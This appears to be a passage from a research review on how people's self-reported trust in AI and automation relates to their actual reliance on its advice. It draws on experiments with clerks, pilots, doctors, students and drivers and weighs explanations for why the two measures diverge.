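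| Method of averaging | Average correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Every correlation counts equally | .15 | 2% |
| Larger samples count more | .165 | 3% |
| Larger samples count more, without Chien and colleagues | .10 | 1% |

The link between reported trust and reliance is weak by any of these methods. The true average correlation could be even lower, because studies left some results out. Wiczorek and Meyer, for example, reported a significant correlation of .31 but gave no figure for another that was not significant. Many other papers measured both trust and reliance without reporting how they correlated.

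An average can also hide opposite relationships. In the work by Huegli and colleagues, people who trusted an automatic aid more were slightly more inclined to agree with it when it raised no alarm (correlations of .13 to .20) but, if anything, less inclined to act on its alarms (−.03 to −.22). A study that combined the two responses might have found no relationship.

Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. These experiments compare levels of reliability rather than individual people, so trust and reliance could both rise across a group even if its more trusting members relied on the automation no more than the others.

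### Newer studies of AI advice

Most of the experiments in that review used alarms, automatic controllers and other machines that predate current AI. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested the link between reported trust and reliance using AI advice and a much larger sample than most. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 real students, participants saw grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made predictions and was right for 11 of the 15 students (73%). About half the participants answered alone first, and the others saw the AI's prediction immediately. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was right. Afterwards, everyone filled in a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's trust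 scale.

| Pair of measures | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score and agreement rate | 298 | .25 | .14 to .35 |
| Trust score and switch rate | 146 | .25 | .09 to .39 |
| Agreement rate and switch rate | 146 | .70 | .60 to .77 |

Spillner and colleagues note that researchers usually want a correlation above .70, or at least above .50, before they conclude that two measures capture the same thing. By that standard, the trust score and the two behavioral measures clearly capture different things.

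The correlation of .70 between the behavioral measures is partly arithmetic, because whenever someone switches to the AI's answer, that answer also counts as an agreement. If two people's first answers match the AI's equally often, their agreement rates will differ only if they differ in how often they switch to the AI's answer or abandon an answer that matched it. The .70 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the behavioral measures share something the questionnaire misses, and it is a poor benchmark for the .25.

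Some factors affected trust but not reliance. Participants who felt they knew little about university studies reported less trust in the AI but relied on it about as much as the others. Trust was higher with explanations among people who answered alone first (3.34 versus 3.20 on a five-point scale) and slightly lower among those who didn't (3.09 versus 3.25), but explanations had no clear effect on reliance.

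The two-step procedure increased overreliance, although earlier work had found that it reduced overreliance. Participants received a flat £3 and their decisions affected no real student, so some may not have tried hard. Spillner and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result. A careless person who saw the AI's answer immediately would probably accept it, while one who had already answered would stick with their first answer. Carelessness should therefore have made overreliance lower in the two-step group. The lack of stakes is more of a problem for the correlations, since people with something to lose might rate and use the same AI differently.

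Two studies of medical advice found links of similar strength. Kopka and colleagues looked at the 146 people whose first decision about how urgently to seek care differed from the AI's. Taking the AI's advice correlated at .24 with scores on Jian's scale and at .35 with the trust items of the team's own scale. It correlated at only .07 with a general disposition to trust, so questions about the particular system or its advice seem to predict reliance better than questions about how trusting people are. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice, which corresponds to a correlation of about .24.

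The link between trust and reliance also depends on which aspect of trust is measured. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, discussed it with a conversational AI and decided again. Trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision, though not strongly (a standardized coefficient of .21, controlling for the person's initial position). The study's other dimensions of trust did not significantly predict it.

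### Seventeen pilots

Some researchers have concluded that there is no link between reported trust and reliance. Ranes and colleagues had 17 US Army aviators complete four trials of about five minutes each in a simulation with four simultaneous tasks. The pilots could hand any task to the automation whenever they liked or when a prompt suggested it. They filled in a six-item questionnaire about their disposition to trust automation before the trials, and Jian's scale after each trial.

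Pilots who scored as more trusting by disposition on one questionnaire gave the automation higher ratings on the other. But neither score significantly predicted how long the pilots left the automation on, how often they handed over tasks unprompted, or how often they accepted prompts. The type of task mattered much more. Pilots handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24.

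Ranes and colleagues write that their results indicate no relationship between belief and behavior, but 17 people are too few to support that. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were .25, as in the student support experiment, a study of 17 people would miss it about five times out of six. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 120 people. Each pilot rated the automation four times, which makes the ratings steadier but doesn't increase the number of pilots.

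The study does provide evidence against a very strong link. If trust and reliance correlated at .7 or more in this setting, a sample of even 17 pilots would probably have been enough to detect it. The pilots were also professionals with an average of about 2,200 flight hours, whereas most of this research uses students or online workers.

### Stronger correlations

The best evidence for a stronger link comes from *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), in which students steered a simulated ship to avoid an oncoming vessel in 40 short scenarios. A decision aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Of the 32 scenarios that required a turn, the aid gave wrong advice in four in the first experiment and eight in the second. After each scenario, students saw a score for how well they had done. At the end, they rated on a ten-point scale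 whether they had trusted the system to give accurate advice.

The correlation between trust and following the advice was .45 in the first experiment, which had 72 students. In the second, which had 56, it was .59 for students who also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation and .67 for those who didn't. Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively low, because even .67 leaves more than half the variation in behavior unexplained, but they are very high compared with the rest of the evidence.

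The correlations are also imprecise. With about 28 students in each group of the second experiment, the true values could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .8. The groups may have been even smaller, since the comparison of their trust ratings includes only 42 people. The first experiment's correlation of .45 isn't new evidence, because it is already among Patton's 25.

The timing of the questions may also have strengthened the link. As in the study by Kopka and colleagues, students rated their trust only after acting, so they may partly have been describing what they had done.

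In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) avoided that problem by asking about trust before each decision. They gave 60 people school science questions and 20 doctors descriptions of patients to diagnose. Each participant worked through 30 problems in two steps. After each problem, they learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between the last trust rating before a decision and the switch rate ranged from .80 to .95.

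These figures are not comparable with the others because they are correlations across averages. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions in which people had first disagreed with the AI, grouped them by trust rating, and calculated one switch rate for each rating. The correlation therefore leaves out the differences among people and decisions at the same rating. Suppose the switch rate rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, with equally many decisions at each rating. The correlation across the 11 ratings is then 1, but across individual decisions it is .25.

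Pooling also mixes two comparisons, one between trusting and wary people and the other between moments when the same person trusts the AI more or less. Trust and reliance could be strongly related within each person even if they were weakly related across people. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that people with generally low trust contribute more of the low-trust decisions.

Their results show that even a modest link between trust and reliance can have serious consequences. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

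A third result is harder to assess. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to judge eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Trust correlated positively (.425) with choosing the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figure, but its separate correlations for the three groups that saw different kinds of explanation are all negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35).

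The correlation could be positive overall and negative in every group only if differences between the groups accounted for more than half the variation in both trust and use of the AI. That is very unlikely, because the groups differed only in the explanations they saw. The negative figures may describe something else, such as how often people consulted the evidence documents, which less trusting participants did more. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the overall correlation of .425 is weak support for a strong link.

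*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, measured only intended reliance, so it can't show whether people who report more trust actually rely more. It recommends also recording, where possible, whether users accept, reject or verify the advice.

### Trust and the acceptance of wrong advice

The evidence mostly suggests that people who trust an AI more rely on it more whether its advice is right or wrong. The dermatologists who trusted the system more were better at adopting its correct advice (higher relative AI reliance) but worse at keeping their own correct answers when its advice was wrong (lower relative self-reliance). Srinivasan and Thomason's participants showed the same pattern, with more overreliance at high trust and more underreliance at low trust. In both studies, trust ratings seem to reflect people's readiness to accept advice more than their ability to tell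 good advice from bad.

The dermatologist study found a much weaker relationship between trust and reliance than two of its percentages suggest. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* states that trust explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance, but the test statistics printed beside those percentages imply about 6% and 4%. The smaller figures are more believable because they fit the 5.8% for weight of advice.

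Even within one experiment, the result can depend on which decision researchers examine. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people make decisions about food with an AI's help. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes about which ingredient was the main source of carbohydrates. For the overall decision, trust did not correlate significantly with reliance, whether the AI was right or wrong.

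### How far the task matters

Chance explains only some of the differences between studies. Among the correlations in Patton's table from at least 50 people, the lowest is −.22 (responses to alarms in Huegli's work) and the highest is .45 (the ship task), and their margins of error do not overlap. The strength of the link therefore seems to depend on the task, but there are too few comparable studies to say which features of a task strengthen it.

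In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' ratings of the assistants mostly rose and fell with their reliance on them, but participants could still rely often on an assistant they rated poorly. They gave one unhelpful assistant an average reliability rating of 2.5 out of 7 and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

The best current estimate of the correlation between reported trust and reliance on AI advice is about .25, because the three studies with samples of more than 100 that measured it most directly all found similar values. With that correlation, in an office of 100 insurance clerks, about 29 of the 50 who trusted the system most would also be among the 50 who accepted the most answers, compared with 25 by chance.

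## Do trust ratings and reliance respond alike to changes in the system?

Designers usually want to compare versions of a system rather than people. They might ask whether clerks will rely on a system more if it explains its answers, or less if it reports uncertainty. Designers could still answer such questions with a trust rating that predicts little about any one clerk's reliance.

Suppose four clerks check 50 answers from an old system and 50 from a new one, and rate their trust in each from 1 to 7.

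| | Old system: rating | Old system: accepted | New system: rating | New system: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk 1 | 2 | 38 | 3 | 44 |
| Clerk 2 | 3 | 30 | 4 | 36 |
| Clerk 3 | 4 | 30 | 5 | 36 |
| Clerk 4 | 5 | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| Average | 3.5 | 34 | 4.5 | 40 |

Ratings and acceptance are uncorrelated within each system, yet comparing the average ratings would lead to the correct conclusion that people rely more on the new system. Conversely, if a friendlier logo raised every rating by a point and left acceptance unchanged, the ratings could still rank the clerks perfectly by acceptance, but someone comparing the averages would wrongly conclude that the logo increased reliance.

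The weak correlation across people therefore doesn't settle whether ratings are useful to designers. Researchers have to change the system and record both measures.

### When both measures moved together

Trust ratings and reliance most clearly respond alike to changes in accuracy. In the older experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, more reliable automation received higher trust ratings and more reliance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports a similar result for conversations with GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI has since retired. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with the assistant, and answered those again. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the condition, and students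 learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, about a question they felt unsure of, it always argued against their first answer.

| Assistant's record | Students who switched to its answer in the fifth conversation | How likely they would be to follow its advice in real life (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

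The assistants ranked in the same order on both measures, although neither measure clearly separated the top two. The rating also measured a stated intention rather than an attitude.

Reliance may change less than trust ratings do. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, including an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people's reliance on an AI fell less than their trust ratings after they saw it make errors. But the two changes are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. If a trust rating drops from 5 to 4 and acceptance of the AI's advice drops from 80% to 70%, neither drop is obviously larger. Researchers can divide each change by how much people vary on that measure, but this makes the change in the noisier measure look smaller.

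Many systems show a confidence score, the AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and this score can also affect both trust ratings and reliance. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low scores reduced trust and agreement with the AI, and people took longer to reach a diagnosis. High scores slightly raised trust but slightly lowered performance, probably because people relied on the AI too much.

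The evidence on explanations is more disputed. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had 65 people judge whether the fat content of 24 pictured meals was above a given percentage. A simulated AI, right three times out of four, made a recommendation for each meal. For half the meals it showed four similar meals as examples, and for the other half it listed the ingredients it had recognized. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 versus 3.44 on a five-point scale). But when its recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with examples. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that trust ratings do not predict how well people perform with an AI.

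That conclusion is sound, but the ratings did match reliance. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. People accepted 52% of its wrong recommendations with ingredient lists and 37% with examples. They accepted its right recommendations about equally often (81% and 78%). Across all the meals, they accepted roughly 74% of recommendations with ingredient lists and 68% with examples. People relied more on the AI whose explanations they trusted more, but most of the extra reliance was on wrong answers.

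The ratings were useful only because people gave them while making real decisions. To save money, researchers often use a proxy task instead, in which people predict what the AI will decide. When Buçinca and colleagues gave 183 people such a task with nearly the same explanations, the ratings reversed, and people trusted the AI more when it showed examples (3.55 versus 3.40). A designer who used these ratings would have expected examples to increase reliance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a proxy task forces people to study the explanations, which they can skip when making their own decisions. Both results held when the researchers repeated the experiments.

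### When only one measure moved

An experiment can find a significant change in reliance but not in trust, even when both changed, if the change in trust was too small to detect. *To Trust or to Think* is an example. It compared simple designs, which showed an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with cognitive forcing designs, which made people click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer alone first. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each one. The AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

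| | Simple designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the differences in overreliance and complexity were significant, but trust fell along with overreliance. The data are compatible with anything from no change in trust to a fall of about 0.4 points, so the experiment doesn't show that cognitive forcing had no effect on trust.

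The paper emphasizes that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose a design by its ratings would therefore probably keep one that led people to accept more of the AI's errors. But the low ratings may partly reflect a real drawback. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, yet accuracy across all the meals was almost the same (56% and 57%), so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy in those cases fell from roughly 72% to 67%.

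Whether ratings respond to a change in the system can also depend on what people are asked to rate. In a 2024 experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. Half the AI's answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" for one group and an impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but" for another.

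| | No uncertainty | First-person phrase | Impersonal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Trusting beliefs (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Trusting intentions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The first-person phrases significantly reduced agreement and trusting intentions, but not trusting beliefs. Researchers who asked only about beliefs would have missed both effects.

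Participants' ratings of single answers matched their reliance more closely than their ratings of the whole system did. The group that saw impersonal expressions of uncertainty agreed with 70.9% of the answers that contained one and 84.7% of the others, and reported less confidence in the uncertain answers. But this group reported no less trust in the system than people who saw no expressions of uncertainty.

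The same experiment showed a clearer mismatch between what participants said and what they did. Participants who used the AI said they had drawn on their own reading of the sources it linked for 64% to 72% of the questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a source's title as reading the source.

The wording of uncertainty can matter far more than it did here. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), reliance was 0% when an answer began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's," 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's," and 96% when it began "I am certain it's." The medical answers also came with supporting text and links, so their opening words may have had less influence.

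### Confidence scores and longer explanations

Confidence scores can help people choose which of an AI's answers to accept without changing how many they accept. Suppose an AI is right on 40 of 50 claims, and an insurance clerk accepts 32 of its right answers and eight of its wrong ones. With confidence scores added, she accepts 37 right answers and three wrong ones. She still accepts 40 in all, so she may see no reason to change her trust rating.

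*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that when people could see the AI's confidence, they followed more of its correct suggestions and fewer of its incorrect ones. People found detailed written explanations helpful, but the explanations hardly changed their reliance. In an earlier experiment summarized in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), confidence scores brought people's trust closer to what the AI could do, but were not enough to improve the decisions that people and AI made together.

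An AI's confidence scores are calibrated if they match its accuracy, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it shows 90%. Scores that are too high can encourage people to follow bad advice, but people may learn to correct for them. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted from the score alone whether an AI's answer was right. They got better at this when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher scores meant lower accuracy. The paper explains the learning with a model in which people adjust both their baseline trust in the AI and how strongly they respond to its scores. A single trust rating can't distinguish these changes, because someone who discovers that the scores are meaningless may start ignoring them without thinking any worse of the AI.

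People also don't always use the AI's confidence scores. In an experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help. The AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched answers, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but made them no more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. People may also have accepted more answers, so neither result shows that confidence rose without a rise in acceptance. The student support experiment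 is closer to a test of that, because explanations shifted trust ratings slightly and had no clear effect on reliance.

### Accuracy that people can't check

Without feedback, even a large change in accuracy may leave reliance unchanged. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes a second experiment, with 128 students, that was the same as the first except that nobody told them the right answers. In the fifth conversation, 90% switched to the assistant's answer when it had always been right, and 89% did when it had always been wrong. Yet when students rated how often the assistant had said incorrect things, they gave the one that was always wrong 4.0 out of 7 and the one that was always right 3.0.

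The students' ratings covered all five conversations. In the first four, which were about questions they felt sure of, the good assistant persuaded them in 83% of disagreements and the bad one in 53%. The ratings may therefore be a fair summary of the whole session. The students' apparent failure to act on the difference between the assistants came in the fifth conversation, when they knew too little to judge the argument.

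That explanation doesn't apply to a third experiment, in which the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the last question, the one students had most confidently answered correctly. With feedback, the assistant that had been right before persuaded 67% of students, and the one that had been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. The assistant's record affected reliance only when students could learn what it was.

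### Hands on the wheel

A driving-simulator study is a much weaker example of reliance changing alone. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) analyzed videos of 25 drivers whose simulated automated car nearly collided with another vehicle. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands at rest) to 5 (a hand at the top of the wheel). In earlier research, drivers who reported less trust held the wheel higher.

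Hand position scores averaged 3.60 in the group whose car was described as partly automated, and 2.45 in the group whose car was described as handling everything unless it asked the driver to take over. The groups' trust ratings, which the researchers had already published, did not differ significantly (3.56 and 3.70 on Jian's scale). Petkac and colleagues concluded that hand position may capture aspects of trust that questionnaires miss.

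But the researchers had told the first group to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brakes, which could explain the whole difference. The simulated car also behaved the same way for both groups, so they had little reason to trust it differently, and the questionnaire may have been accurate. Petkac and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with instructions may have affected the result, though they discuss only the second group's instructions.

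### When the measures pointed in opposite directions

*Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?* (Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2021) named the idea that people can lose trust in a system and still follow it. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024), the study's 156 participants answered multiple-choice comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot. They trusted incorrect advice less than correct advice, but still changed their answers to match the incorrect advice.

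People can trust bad advice less and follow it less often, yet still follow it some of the time. To show that trust and reliance diverged, researchers would have to compare how often people followed correct and incorrect advice. In the same experiment, telling people how accurate the system was raised both trust and reliance among those who got incorrect advice and lowered both among those who got correct advice. Trust and reliance therefore responded alike to the one feature that Schmitt and colleagues added to the system, even though that feature made reliance worse.

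Clearer reversals appear when people choose between an AI and a human. In *Does Trust Even Matter?*, a University of Maine study, Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed 444 people, who overall trusted human rideshare drivers more than autonomous vehicles. Later, 72 of them chose in the laboratory between a ride in an autonomous vehicle and one with a human driver. Whatever their trust rating, 97% chose the autonomous vehicle, the opposite of what the survey would have predicted.

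Fink and colleagues attribute the choices partly to curiosity and the immediate situation. Someone who has never ridden in an autonomous vehicle might try it once in a study and still choose a human driver for a trip to the airport. Only about two people in the experiment chose the human driver, too few to compare with the rest, so it also can't show whether trust matters for individual choices.

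The interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) suggest that such reversals aren't limited to novelties. Students said they trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They criticized AI for inventing facts and being weak at mathematics. One explained that AI was the only option when they were stuck at two in the morning. Greater trust in human experts would not have changed that, because none were available at that hour.

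### Which changes a trust rating can detect

When the AI became more or less accurate and people could see the results, trust ratings have been a fairly reliable guide to whether reliance rose or fell. The evidence is thinner for low confidence scores and for different styles of explanation, with only one experiment on each here. The explanation result also depended on people rating the AI during a real task. Even in these cases, ratings have not shown how much reliance changed, or whether people had begun to follow more right answers or more wrong ones.

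Trust ratings have predicted reliance poorly when designers changed the steps of a task or when a warning affected only some answers. They have done no better when accuracy changed without feedback, since people can think less of an AI and still follow it on the next hard question. They have also predicted the wrong choice when people chose between an AI and a human that differed in novelty or availability.

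If the insurance office installs a more accurate system and tells clerks about every error, their trust ratings will probably show whether they now rely on it more. If the office instead makes them wait 30 seconds for each answer, it should use the log to check whether their reliance has changed.

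## Why the measures diverge

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for why reported trust correlates weakly with reliance, and why changing a system sometimes affects only one of them. The measures may be noisy. The questions may be too general to predict particular acts. People may rely on a system for reasons other than trust. The way people form their ratings may distort those ratings. Or trust and reliance may be different things that nobody should expect to match closely.

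Questionnaires and behavioral measures also correlate weakly outside AI research. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) lists average correlations of 0 to .20 between the two for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. Attitudes usually predict behavior better than that. *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action* (Schulze and Wittmann, 2003) tabulates five earlier meta-analyses of attitudes and behavior, with average correlations from .21 to .47. The average of .15 in Patton's review of automation is below that range, and the estimate of .25 for AI advice is near the bottom of it. A good explanation should therefore show why trust in machines predicts behavior worse than most attitudes do.

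### Noisy measures

Researchers can estimate what a correlation would be without random error by running the classical formula backward:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If a trust questionnaire has a reliability of .9 and a record of reliance has one of .5, correcting for measurement error raises Patton's average correlation of .15 to .15 / √(.9 × .5), or about .22. Trust would then account for 5% of the variation in reliance instead of 2%. The same correction raises .25 to about .37. For the correction to raise .15 to .7, the behavioral record would need a reliability of about .05, meaning that almost all of its variation was noise.

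The figure of .5 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Dang and colleagues give the definition:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Results on many behavioral tasks vary little between people because psychologists designed the tasks to produce the same effect in nearly everyone. This consistency helps experiments detect the effect, but it makes the tasks unreliable measures of individuals, a problem known as the reliability paradox. If every clerk in an insurance office accepts 46 to 48 of an AI's 50 answers, researchers can learn little from their logs about how the clerks differ.

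Behavioral records also have a lot of error variance when each person makes few decisions. Suppose people's true acceptance rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A record of 15 decisions per person would have a reliability of about .43, and one of 60 decisions about .75.

Researchers can therefore test for noise by collecting more decisions. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* took a similar approach with existing data and found that smaller, less reliable samples of people's responses underestimated the correlations between tasks. If noise is hiding a strong link between trust and reliance, the correlation should rise steadily as people make more decisions. If it levels off at .3, something other than noise is keeping it low.

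In other fields, random measurement error has not fully explained why measures diverge. Armitage and Christian report that Corey used an established, reliable attitude scale in 1937 and still found a correlation of only .02 with behavior. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* found a correlation of about .3 between speed and accuracy measures from the same tasks, which rose to only about .5 when corrected for measurement error. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people who rated themselves better at monitoring their own thinking did worse on some tests of it, although the questionnaire's reliability was .86. Random error pulls correlations toward zero but doesn't systematically reverse them.

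Noise is also a poor explanation for large differences between group averages, because random errors mostly cancel out across a group.

### General questions and particular acts

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that researchers often compare attitudes with the wrong behavior. They described attitudes and behavior by four elements: target, action, context and time. In the research they reviewed, attitudes strongly predicted behavior only when at least the target and the action corresponded closely. This is the principle of correspondence. A person's attitude to religion, for example, is a poor guide to whether she will attend church. Armitage and Christian give an example that specifies all four elements: a person's attitude to exercising, to get fit, in the gym, in the next week.

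The item "The system is dependable" specifies a target but no action, context or time. The item "This morning I would enter the system's reading of a date without looking at the form" describes what the clerk does much more closely, so it should predict her log better. The principle also implies that a general rating should predict many acts combined better than it predicts a single act, which may depend on the quirks of one form.

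The health advice study by Kopka and colleagues and *Personalized to Persuade* both fit this pattern. In the health advice study, more specific questions better predicted whether people took the AI's advice, although trust in the particular advice may have predicted this better than trust in the system only by chance. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 38% to 44% of participants, depending on the condition, switched from approval to rejection after talking with the AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence helped predict the final decision.

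Matching the measures more closely probably won't help much, though. Schulze and Wittmann tested this across 27 studies and found consistent but rather small effects. Many studies of AI advice also match their measures fairly well already. In the student support experiment, people rated the same AI they had just used, and the researchers pooled 15 decisions per person, but the correlation was still only .25.

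A question can also match an act so closely that it measures intention rather than trust, as "Will you accept the next answer?" does. Even intentions predict behavior imperfectly, with average correlations of .41 to .62 in the meta-analyses that Schulze and Wittmann list.

A questionnaire may predict reliance poorly because its questions don't match the decisions people make, or because the measures are noisy. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people either general questions or questions closely matched to the decisions. They would keep the number of questions and decisions the same for both groups and check that the two sets of questions are equally reliable. If the matched questions still predicted reliance better, noise could not explain the difference.

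### Other reasons to rely on a machine

People's confidence in themselves affects whether they use a machine. Lee and Moray reached this conclusion in the 1990s from their work with operators of a simulated pasteurization plant. Gao and Lee later built it into a mathematical model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe:

preference for automation = trust in the automation − confidence in oneself

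In the model, trust and self-confidence each change gradually as people combine their previous level with new evidence about the machine's abilities or their own. Suppose trust and self-confidence vary equally among people and are unrelated. Even if reliance perfectly followed the difference between the two, it would correlate with trust alone at only .71.

Patton tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, about 150 students dispatched trucks from a simulated warehouse while matching package codes. They had two chances to turn on an alarm that signaled when a truck was full. Students who never turned it on trusted it less than the others did, but those who used it once and those who used it twice trusted it about equally. Self-confidence differed among all three groups and was lowest among those who used the alarm both times.

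In the third experiment, 86 people tried to spot a hostile ship among two, 15 or 28, and could turn on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. Use of the aid correlated at .12 with trust, −.28 with self-confidence and .32 with trust minus self-confidence. One group of 41 people worked first with two ships and then with 15.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the aid | 3.20 | 3.21 |
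| Average confidence in oneself | 3.31 | 2.43 |
| Turned the aid on | 45% | about 70% |

Trust ratings stayed the same while use of the aid rose by about 25 percentage points. This is good evidence that people can rely on a machine more without trusting it more. However, practice may have contributed to the increase, because everyone in this group saw the two ships first.

The evidence for the exact formula, trust minus self-confidence, is weaker. It predicted use only slightly better than self-confidence alone and left about 90% of the variation unexplained. Patton also notes that Wiczorek and Meyer found that trust, not self-confidence, affected reliance on an aid that was always on. Deciding whether to turn an aid on may differ from deciding whether to agree with it.

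Self-confidence can also predict skill poorly. In Patton's second experiment, which used the same kind of ship task, people's accuracy without the aid had almost no correlation (.007) with how often they turned it on.

Workload can also increase reliance. According to Patton, several experiments found that as their work gets harder, people depend more on an aid that is always present, perhaps because they can't keep up without it. But students in the warehouse experiment did not use the alarm more when their code-matching task was harder. The alarm helped only with the trucks, so they may not have seen it as a way to handle the extra work.

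How easy it is to check an answer also matters, because someone who distrusts the answer can check it instead of rejecting it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people with lower trust scores made more use of the evidence behind an AI's verdicts (a correlation of −.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If the evidence supports the AI's answer, a wary person may accept it just as a trusting one would. When checking is easy, trust should therefore predict acceptance of the AI's wrong answers better than acceptance of its right ones.

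People sometimes rely on a source they trust less because the one they trust more has other drawbacks. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a bother. AI was private and always available, and one student admitted to using it "way more than I probably should."

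The paper suggests that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, but eight interviews can't establish that. The researchers used students' own reports of their AI use, and comparing AI with teaching assistants doesn't show whether students who trust AI more also use it more. Still, the interviews show why making AI more or less trustworthy might have little effect on how much students use it.

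If time pressure, difficulty checking answers, or embarrassment about asking for help is hiding the effect of trust, removing these causes should strengthen the correlation between questionnaire scores and reliance. Researchers could test this by giving some people plenty of time, easy ways to check answers, and a human expert they can consult anonymously. They could also test the same people again a week later to see whether noise is the problem. If it is, people's behavior would vary from one week to the next. A clerk who accepts nearly everything because she doubts herself, however, will probably do so again, even if her behavior has little to do with her trust in the system.

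### How people arrive at a rating

People usually rate their trust after using a system, so they have to summarize what they remember. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* cites a similar explanation for mismatches between questionnaires and laboratory tasks in another field, namely that a questionnaire covers a long period and a task only a moment.

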